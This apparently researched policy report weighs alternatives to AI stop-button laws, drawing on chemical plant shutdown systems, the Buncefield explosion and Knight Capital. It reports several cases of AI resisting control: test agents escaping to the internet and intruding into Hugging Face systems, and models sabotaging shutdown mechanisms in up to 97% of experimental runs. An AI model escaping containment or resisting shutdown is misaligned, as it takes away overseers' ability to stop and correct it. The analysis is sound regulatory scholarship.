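# Performance-based alternatives to stop-button requirements in AI regulation

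## What stop-button laws require, and the four designs proposed instead

A stop-procedure mandate legally requires that a person be able to interrupt an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it runs. The best-known is in Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would create another. The idea comes from machines with emergency stops, such as escalators, factory presses and trains, where a person who can halt the machine seems to be in charge of it.

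Critics object that AI systems often act faster than people can notice a fault and respond, and that people make poor monitors of machines that seldom fail. These critics, and others with different concerns, want the law to rely more on limits to what a system may do, safeguards that act without a person, tests before release, or liability for harm. Regulators and courts have long used all four outside AI, in chemical plants, financial markets, road vehicles, aircraft and hazardous industries, so there is a record to judge them by. Only some of the four are "performance-based" as scholars classify rules.

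### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and systems in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

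The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in a way to interrupt it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, supplies the people to oversee it. The legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the provider must also describe its oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use, and that the deployer has a separate duty under Article 26(5) to suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk.

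Under the Act, overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may either build an oversight measure into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify one for the deployer to put in place. The Act doesn't set a time limit for the halt or specify who in the deployer's organisation may order one, on what evidence, or what happens if it fails. As Perez points out, no public authority has any power over the button. National authorities can separately order the operator of a non-compliant system to correct, withdraw or recall it, but the operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply.

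As of December 2026, the duty does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in expert services, cites this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Problems with the technical standards that companies need in order to comply contributed to the delay.

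The transition rules narrow the duty further. An Annex III system on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 and never substantially modified may therefore never need a stop procedure under the Act. The Omnibus also moved machinery, where the stop button originated, to a part of Annex I where fewer of the Act's obligations apply.

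### The AI Kill Switch Act

Article 14 gives whoever uses a particular system a way to stop it, while the American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies to the companies that build the most powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the press release for the bill, describes a requirement that developers keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems.

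According to Perez, the duty would fall on developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), cut off access, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut down a system entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a defined incident. In the Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) describes the trigger as a "loss-of-control scenario" in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

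The bill is the first American proposal that would give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It is also unusual in requiring developers to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its operating records when a stop order arrives, so that investigators can find out what happened. It does not cover the servers, chips or power supply on which a model runs, and it does not set the sequence in which developers should apply the four measures. The bill is not law, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the last weeks of the outgoing Congress.

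### The arithmetic of a late stop

Both laws depend on someone noticing trouble, deciding to act and carrying the stop through. The objection from speed can be put as a product:

harmful actions before the stop = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself through other programs, is making 50 wrong changes a second to a customer database. If the staff need 20 seconds to notice the fault, agree to stop the agent and shut it down, it will have made 1,000 wrong changes by then. To limit the number to ten, they would have to do all of this in a fifth of a second, about the time a person needs just to press a key when a light comes on.

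The formula counts actions but doesn't measure the harm they do. A thousand draft emails in a folder are only a nuisance, while a thousand payments to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The formula can also undercount. An agent works through several components, often on machines that different firms control, and Perez notes that other programs may still carry out the model's earlier instructions after it stops producing output. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo messages already sent or orders already placed.

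Real cases suggest that the halt is often the shortest of the three delays. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI, which was in the best position to shut the agents down, traced the attack to its agents four days later.

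People can take too long to decide to stop even when the danger is in plain view. In February 2026, an escalator at a Boston-area transit station trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Perez, who recounts the case, also cites a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one.

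With automated vehicles, the whole sequence may have to fit into a few seconds. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine what she was or whether their paths would meet. The human driver responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

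A late stop still prevents most of the harm when harm accumulates slowly. If an automated scoring tool wrongly turns down 100 applicants a day and an agency takes a month to investigate, the tool will harm about 3,000 people before it goes out of service. Without the stop, it would harm 36,500 in a year. The objection that stops come too late is strongest where harm accumulates quickly or where a single action does irreparable damage.

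It also shows other options for the law, which could lower the rate of action, reduce the damage a single action can do, or remove people from detection and decision-making. Perez gives the example of trains. A statute cannot change the physics that determines how long a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep the braking distance short enough for the danger.

### The person at the button

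A second criticism, largely separate from speed, is that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that assign a person to check an algorithm. According to Perez, it found that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. Overseers tend to accept a machine's errors and sometimes override its correct decisions. Their attention also fades when they rarely need to intervene, as with an emergency stop.

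Green proposes that a public agency justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. He writes about government decisions, which may take weeks to cause harm when they are wrong, so his argument does not depend on the arithmetic above.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticize legislators for adding a person to an automated system without settling what the person is for. The role might be to correct errors, to keep things going when the machine breaks down, to give reasons to the people affected, or to take responsibility, and each calls for different skills and powers. They want the law to name the role and then regulate person and machine together. They also warn that designers have reasons to include a person who has no effective means of control, because that person can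 absorb the blame. They adopt the term "liability sponge" for someone in this position.

These critics describe nominal control, which is a control that exists on paper but cannot change the outcome in time or does not work when someone needs it. They argue against treating the power to stop a machine as sufficient, but none of them concludes that people should not have that power.

### What the record of incidents shows

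Perez has tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and how much the law has to do with it. For the legal part, a survey of forty instruments (statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies) found a binding stop requirement of some kind in only seven. Three of the seven apply to AI systems in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean framework act and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. The share is low partly because the forty include voluntary policies, but most of the binding statutes surveyed also lack a stop requirement.

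The incident data come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements between the models under rules fixed in advance and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

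In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A product withdrawn after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops that did occur, institutions made 209, or 87%:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or organisation behind it | 76 |
| An agency or other executive authority | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

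The last row is weak evidence for the speed objection. The coders' main questions did not cover how fast each harm unfolded. The row also counts any cut-off that fired inside the system in real time, so its low number is as much evidence against automatic safeguards as against buttons. And a cut-off that works well may leave no harm to report. The figures do show that institutions, which seldom act within seconds, have done most of the stopping so far.

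Perez also classified the 972 incidents without a stop by what was missing. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system but did not, which is the clearest form of nominal control. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Most of these lacked legal authority: in 506 cases the means existed but no one had the authority to use them or compel their use, while in the remaining 126 the technology was lacking.

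For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the balance was reversed, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. This finding bears most directly on stop-button laws because it suggests that, even with a legal power to halt such systems, there would often have been no technical means of doing so. It rests on few cases, though. Fifteen of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, the kind of system that now worries legislators.

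Perez acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. After a check of 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, Perez changed five. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. That split also depends on a convention that counts deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. A reader who thinks that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance would count many of those cases as technical gaps instead. The convention affects the finding on agentic systems less, since that finding mostly concerns cars and robots, but how autonomous a system was is one of the judgements on which the models agreed less often.

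Perez argues that the law should still provide for stopping AI agents, because complex and tightly coupled systems fail routinely, whatever precautions their makers take, and a stop is what remains when the ordinary safeguards have failed. A single switch is not enough, because an agent runs in several places at once and a capable agent may work against the switch. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Perez therefore proposes stops in layers. Companies would have to maintain the means to halt an agent at each place where a halt is possible, and a public authority would have emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. A second layer would contain and repair the damage when a stop fails.

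This is closer to the critics' position than it sounds. Perez accepts that engineers cannot guarantee a stop from inside the agent, and infers that regulation has to shift to permissions that restrict what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it. Some of Perez's stops involve no person either. The remaining disagreement is whether the other designs can replace a human stop or only reduce how often people need it. The second position is easier to defend on present evidence.

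### Four designs, and who argues for them

No single critic needs to propose all four alternatives, and the people who favour one often have doubts about another.

An operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions within which a system may run, with limits that the system cannot change. The limit might be a speed, a stretch of road, a sum of money or a list of permitted commands. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the AI Act, gives one reason to regulate at this level: the risk an agent poses depends on its surroundings, the tools it can reach and its permissions, so the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

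The AI Act's preamble already contains the basic idea of this design. Recital 73 calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", alongside the human power to intervene. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law without creating duties of their own, and Article 14 does not repeat the phrase. The EU's legislators wanted both limits and a stop button, but explicitly wrote only the button into the binding text.

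An automatic safeguard is a mechanism, separate from the main system, that blocks, limits or halts it when a measurement crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a human decision. Unlike an envelope, which confines a system all the time, it acts only when something goes wrong. Chemical plants use such safeguards to shut down automatically, and some aircraft controls can overrule the crew. Perez thinks the safest arrangement is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person. An automatic safeguard cuts the time for detection and decision to almost nothing, provided an instrument can measure the dangerous condition.

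Tests before release are meant to keep dangerous systems from running at all. Green's demand for evidence before adoption fits this design, though he wants the algorithm and its overseer tested together. The AI Act's conformity assessment fits it too, since a maker or an outside body must show that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, though a person who claims that a defective product injured them must still prove the defect. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to choose whatever precautions work, but liability does not itself interrupt a system. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for liability as the main instrument, rather than the EU's approach of regulating risks in advance, and would divide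 it between developers and deployers according to where the harm originates. The paper argues for liability in general, so a legislator could accept its argument without accepting strict liability.

### Which of them are performance standards

Scholars of regulation classify rules by what they fix. A prescriptive rule for car brakes dictates the means, such as a particular type of brake on every wheel. A performance standard sets the result, such as stopping within a given distance from a given speed, and leaves the means to the manufacturer. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) defines performance-based regulation in this way and also describes management-based regulation, which requires a firm to evaluate the risks of its own business and plan how to deal with them. Under a management-based rule, a car maker would have to run a programme to find and correct brake faults. A liability rule would require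 none of this, but would make the manufacturer pay for crashes caused by faulty brakes.

Only some of these designs are performance standards by that test. A cap on an agent's spending is a fixed limit on conduct, closer to a prescriptive rule than to a performance standard. A rule requiring every plant to have an automatic shutdown is also prescriptive, and becomes a performance standard only if it also states how reliably the shutdown must work. Testing before release enforces a performance standard if there is a pass mark, but is management-based if the law only requires the firm to test and keep a record. Strict liability is not a standard of any kind, because it doesn't specify what a company must achieve.

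Article 14(4)(e) does not fit neatly into the scheme. It resembles a performance standard in that the phrase "or a similar procedure" leaves the means partly open, and a halt in a safe state is a result. But it lacks a measure of success. If it set a maximum time to reach the safe state and a required reliability, it would be much closer to the alternatives its critics prefer.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that a general-purpose AI model that can write code, give medical advice and run a customer-service desk presents too many different risks for one prescriptive rule to fit. The usual alternative is to regulate results, through performance standards or through liability after harm occurs. They doubt that this will work either, because both are hard to monitor and enforce for a product with so many uses. An authority would have to specify in advance which outputs are harmful, and then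 find them among an enormous number of others.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) starts from much the same observation. General-purpose systems have no shared purpose, so rules for them tend to focus on what is easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training, and end up broad but shallow. The paper proposes a different remedy, which is to regulate applications and their effects, where a regulator can at least say what a good result would be. An older proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), also focuses on outcomes. Government would set the outcomes, independent private regulators would write and enforce the detailed rules, and every company would have to submit to one of these regulators.

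Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules, which they compare to a leash, whereas a prescriptive limit is like a fixed guardrail. A company would have to look for the risks in its own system, plan for them, monitor the results and open its records to auditors. Such rules have had some success elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan for its prevention, and foodborne illness declined after regulators required similar planning from food producers. Coglianese and Crum add that the rules do not guarantee good results.

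The obvious difficulty with the leash, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, is that it depends on continuing vigilance by managers and engineers. They have a real advantage over the person at a stop button, because they work over months rather than seconds. But a company can write an excellent plan and then neglect it, and an auditor who reads the plan may never find out.

Their warning does not apply everywhere, either. They accept that an AI-assisted braking system in a car should pass the same test as any other brake, because the task is narrow and success is easy to define. The same reasoning may apply to some uses of general-purpose models. Nobody can list every harmful sentence a model might produce, but if the model can act only through a payments account, an inspector can count the payments and compare them with the limit. Restricting what a system may do can make its performance measurable,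 even if the underlying model is still general. This would not help with a public chatbot, where the concern is the output itself.

### Three questions for any control

The disputes over stop buttons turn on three questions, and they apply equally to the designs meant to replace them.

Controls differ in whether they act before the harm. Whether a human stop does so depends on the product calculated above and on whether the damage can be undone. Limits and tests are meant to act before the harm. Liability always applies afterward, and can prevent only harms that a company foresees and would rather avoid than pay for.

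A safeguard can meet requirements on paper and still fail in service. The escalator button in the Boston-area station failed even though it was in place and properly marked. Similarly, in 340 incidents, someone could have stopped an AI system and did not. Automatic devices can also fail, through poor maintenance or a wrongly set threshold, and a test can fail by measuring conditions that never occur in use.

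Stop buttons and the proposed alternatives both raise the question of who sets the control and who checks them. Under Article 14, the provider designs the stop, the deployer's staff operate it, and no public authority may use it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would maintain the switch and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its use. Someone also has to choose the number for a spending limit, a shutdown threshold or a pass mark, and very often only the company being regulated knows enough to do so.

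## Chemical plants: automatic shutdown with a reliability target

Chemical plants and fuel depots have long used automatic safeguards of the kind that critics of stop buttons want for AI. Their engineers specify how often such a safeguard may fail. They can use these figures to compare an automatic shutdown with a human operator, and to work out what happens when either is missing. But the figures can be badly wrong about the equipment on site, as they were at an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005.

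### How an automatic shutdown works

Engineers call the device a safety instrumented system. A sensor measures a dangerous condition, a logic unit compares the measurement with a threshold, and a final device, usually a valve, brings the plant to a safe state. For example, when petrol flowing from a pipeline into a tank reaches a set height, a switch near the top reacts, the logic unit cuts the signal that holds the inlet valve open, and a spring closes the valve.

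The threshold has to allow for the time the device takes to act. If petrol arrives at 900 cubic metres an hour and the valve takes three minutes to close, another 45 cubic metres will enter the tank after the switch reacts, so the switch must sit low enough to leave room for them. The same calculation applies to a late stop, but here engineers can measure the delays in advance. Automatic shutdown therefore does well at acting before the harm occurs.

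Choosing what to measure takes care. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a reactor whose contents may overheat if stirring stops. A speed sensor on the stirrer's shaft will show a normal reading even if the blades have fallen off, so HSE recommends measuring torque instead.

The safe state differs from plant to plant. For a tank it is a closed valve, but a reactor may need emergency cooling or a chemical that slows the reaction. This is why Perez treats the plant as a model for laws that govern the order of a shutdown. Where they can, designers make the device fail towards safety. For example, a spring closes the valve when the power or air supply fails. Emergency cooling needs power to run, so it needs a backup supply instead. Designers also duplicate parts, for instance by fitting three sensors and letting any two trigger the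 shutdown. According to HSE, the valve and the mechanism that moves it are often the least reliable part.

HSE also expects the shutdown to be independent of the ordinary controls, which keep the plant within its normal range. If both rely on the same sensor, a single fault can cause the tank to overfill and disable the protection against overfilling. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol spill that occurred because the overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system and failed with it. Shutdown logic that runs on software is also vulnerable to sabotage. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram its safety controllers.

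### What the law requires, and what the standard adds

In the United States, the main legal text is the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal workplace safety rule that is largely management-based. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process, update the analysis at least every five years, set safe operating limits, and inspect and test equipment, including emergency shutdown systems. They must also assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so the rule includes a human stop. It sets no numerical reliability target, but requires equipment and tests to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices".

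In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires the operator, the company that runs the site, to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and to be able to prove at any time that it has done so. The directive is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical release in 1976 led to the first version. For the most hazardous sites, it also requires a safety report demonstrating "adequate safety and reliability" in design, operation and maintenance. The authority examines the report and can prohibit the use of the site. The directive does not say what level of reliability is adequate.

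Engineers take their figures from IEC 61511, a standard for safety instrumented systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It uses four safety integrity levels. For a device that has to act no more than about once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the probability that the device fails when the plant needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
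| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

A target of this kind is a performance standard in the strict sense, but IEC 61511 does not set the level a particular plant needs. Its part on choosing a level (IEC, 2016) provides a framework for determining it from an analysis of the plant's own risks.

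The standard gets its legal force indirectly, because HSE's *Discipline guidance* recognises it as relevant good practice for judging whether a company has complied with the law. A legislature can therefore require adequate protection in general terms while engineers keep the technical detail up to date.

### The calculation

To choose a level, companies often use a method called layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails to deal with it. Suppose a fault in the ordinary controls begins to overfill a tank once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. The automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. Then:

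0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years

The same sum gives the effect of losing either safeguard:

| Working safeguards | Calculation | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and automatic shutdown | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 10,000 years |
| Automatic shutdown only | 0.1 × 0.01 | One in 1,000 years |
| Operator only | 0.1 × 0.1 | One in 100 years |
| Neither | 0.1 | One in 10 years |

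Removing the operator makes accidents ten times as frequent on average over the long run, and losing the shutdown makes them a hundred times as frequent. Among a thousand such tanks, there would still be an average of about one accident every ten years with both safeguards working, and about ten a year if none of the shutdowns worked.

The figure for the operator comes from HSE, which assumes that a person in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. A company may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred at best, and only if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review.

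The analyst can also start from the accident rate the company will accept and calculate how reliable the shutdown must be. If the company accepts one accident in 10,000 years and has an operator who meets the one-in-ten figure, the shutdown may fail one time in a hundred. Without the operator, it may fail only one time in a thousand, which requires better equipment or more frequent tests. A human stop is therefore worth having here, although it is the weaker safeguard.

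HSE also limits the reliability a company may claim for its ordinary controls. It does not accept a claimed rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the company designs and manages those controls as a safety system. A regulator could treat AI the same way, by assuming a minimum failure rate whatever the developer claims and requiring separate protection against those failures. HSE already advises treating a learning system that directly controls a chemical process as novel, with its own risk assessment. Choosing the rate would be the hard part, because AI developers lack the long service records that engineers have for valves and gauges.

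Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown share a sensor that fails one time in a hundred, the tank will overflow at least once every 1,000 years on average, however alert the operator is. An AI system that worked against its own safeguard would violate the independence assumption more completely, because the same cause would produce both its misbehaviour and the safeguard's failure.

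Safeguards that rely on people can also fail together. After the 2005 explosion, the Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of regulators and industry, published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Its simplest rule for human error is that analysts should not count on an operator whose mistake started an overfill to respond correctly to the alarm. The group also warns that checks by colleagues often reduce risk less than people expect, partly because operators may be reluctant to check one another.

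### How much time a person needs

Under a common rule of thumb in this kind of analysis, an operator counts as a safeguard only if there are at least ten minutes to respond between the alarm and the accident, and more if someone must work out the cause or walk to a valve. By that rule, staff who have 20 seconds to stop a faulty software agent do not count as a safeguard. Even if they had ten minutes, an agent making 50 wrong changes a second would make 30,000 in that time.

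Even an operator with enough time to respond can misread an alarm. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff took them for a familiar problem with liquid in the pipes. The toxic release behind the alarms killed four workers. HSE's guidance says that the response to a safety-related alarm should be written down, simple, obvious and always the same, and that operators should be trained in it. A specialist at the regulator's laboratory, HSL (2016), observed that many petrochemical processes rely on operators for critical tasks, which gives plants good reason to follow this guidance.

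### How an untested safeguard decays

A shutdown that has to act once in ten years spends almost all its life waiting, and it can break during that time without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability of a hidden fault grows until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and the company tests the device every T years. Just after a test, the probability that the device is dead is close to zero, and just before the next it is about λT. The average lies halfway between:

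average probability of failure when needed ≈ λT ÷ 2

If a hidden fault occurs once in 50 years, λ is 0.02. With yearly tests, the average probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or one in a hundred, as in the worked example. With a test every ten years, it is 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.1, or one in ten. Accidents rise from one in 10,000 years to one in 1,000, even though the equipment and operator are the same. By the end of the ten years, the chance that the shutdown system has already failed is nearly one in five.

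HSE's rule of thumb is to test a shutdown device about ten times as often as it is likely to be needed, and about ten times as often as it is likely to fail. A device needed once in ten years would be tested every year.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault, which HSE says is not always true. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder uses it up, and the usual tests for some other parts are impossible while the plant is running. If yearly tests miss a tenth of the faults and the device stays in service for 20 years, the missed faults alone add 0.002 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.02 to the average probability of failure. The total is then about 0.03, three times the figure calculated by assuming that tests find every fault.

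A test can do harm if the technician forgets to put the device back into service. HSE wants test procedures to explain how staff restore each sensor and check that it is back in service.

### The explosion at Buncefield

On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London. Total ran this part of the depot for Hertfordshire Oil Storage, its joint venture with Chevron. The tank had a gauge that displayed the level in the control room and set off three alarms as it rose. Above the alarm levels was an independent high-level switch, meant to close the pipeline valves automatically. The regulators who investigated the accident gave the full account in 2011, after the criminal trials, in the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards, the British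 regime for such sites.)

The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. Petrol kept rising in the tank, but the reading stayed below the alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The high-level switch did not work either, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from the tank's roof. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers alerted staff to it, and someone pressed the fire alarm button at 6:01. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

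The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, fifteen times the ten minutes in the rule of thumb. But they controlled the filling by waiting for the alarms, which depended on the same gauge.

Their screen also showed a red emergency button that should have closed the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it to the system. Some of the supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button. To stop the pipeline that was filling the tank, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site. The button is as clear an example of nominal control as any in the AI debate. The automatic safeguard meant to make up for such failures did not work either.

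The switch had a lever for testing. A technician raised it to imitate a full tank, then returned it to horizontal to put the switch back in service. The lever also had a lower position, for tanks where the same model guarded against low levels. On a tank that needed protection from overfilling, that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to keep the lever horizontal, but the maker, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. As a result, the switch could pass a periodic test and be left disabled afterwards.

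The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called Motherwell, but nobody established the cause. The supervisors did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

The supervisors did not fully trust the equipment. They kept a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one asked for a back-up high-level switch because the gauges had become unreliable. As the gauges got worse, the depot depended more on the switches, yet nobody on the site knew that the switch on Tank 912 needed a padlock. Managers had also knowingly kept tanks in use without working switches. In 2004 Tank 912 stayed in use for about three months after its previous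 switch had failed, and a busy tank nearby ran for at least nine months without one.

These facts would have invalidated any calculation that assumed one fault every ten years. Fourteen failures in a little over 100 days is a rate of about 50 a year. Not all of them happened while the tank was filling, and the supervisors noticed some. Had they all happened during filling and gone unnoticed, even a working switch with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure would have let the tank overflow about once every two years. An automatic shutdown can work in service, but someone has to test it, return it to working order and record related faults, and all three failed at Buncefield.

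### Who sets the target and who checks it

The company supplies most of the numbers. It estimates how often things go wrong, chooses a tolerable accident rate, works out how reliable the shutdown system must be and schedules the tests. Public authorities can check this work. As Perez notes, authorities in Europe must prohibit the use of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. The weak point of this oversight is detecting those deficiencies.

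Buncefield had both independent audits and a safety report. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the audits checked whether the depot had safety systems, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked. A contractor wrote the safety report for Hertfordshire Oil Storage, which had no employees. The company's board met twice a year and never scrutinised the report, parts of which described what the company hoped to do. A reader can find such a report satisfactory even when the lever on the tank is in the wrong position.

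After the explosion, the official investigation board recommended automatic overfill protection that was physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. Depots had to use layers of protection analysis to work out how reliable this protection should be. Regulators reviewed a sample of the results and found some fundamental errors, according to a draft pipeline industry paper (UKOPA, 2008). The Process Safety Leadership Group's list of common mistakes includes unjustified reliability figures for valves, data that did not match the site's own experience, and no allowance for faults that disable several safeguards at once. If an analyst assumes that a shutdown fails one time in a hundred when it really fails one time in ten, the calculated accident rate will be ten times too low, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

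Regulators improved people's ability to stop a delivery at the same time. The UK government's response, *The Buncefield Investigation*, lists among its first priorities giving the receiving depot control over stopping a delivery in an emergency. It treated the automatic safeguard and the person as adding to each other's protection, as in the calculation.

The European Parliament and Council's current directive also addresses the missing fault records by requiring operators to have procedures for reporting and investigating near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed. If a gauge stuck 14 times, an inspector should now be able to find records of it. In the United States, the process safety rule would not cover a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield, because the eCFR text exempts flammable liquids stored at atmospheric pressure.

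## Automated trading: limits that act before an order reaches the market

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. US law already required brokers to have automatic limits that block mistaken orders before they reach an exchange. Knight had some limits, but none could stop the faulty program.

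### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's share markets, traced the fault to Knight's router. This program splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

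In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme. The new code reused a software flag that had once switched on the abandoned function. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

On 1 August, orders carrying the flag started the old function on the eighth server. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

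Dividing the loss by 2,700 seconds gives about $170,000 a second. At that average rate, a person who cut the router off from the market would have made this difference:

| Time of the stop | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9 million | $459 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
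| 30 minutes | $307 million | $153 million |

The figures are rough, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares, and the router did not send orders at a constant rate. A human stop after five minutes would have avoided almost nine-tenths of the loss, and a stop before the market opened would have avoided all of it. From 8:01, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the abandoned function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

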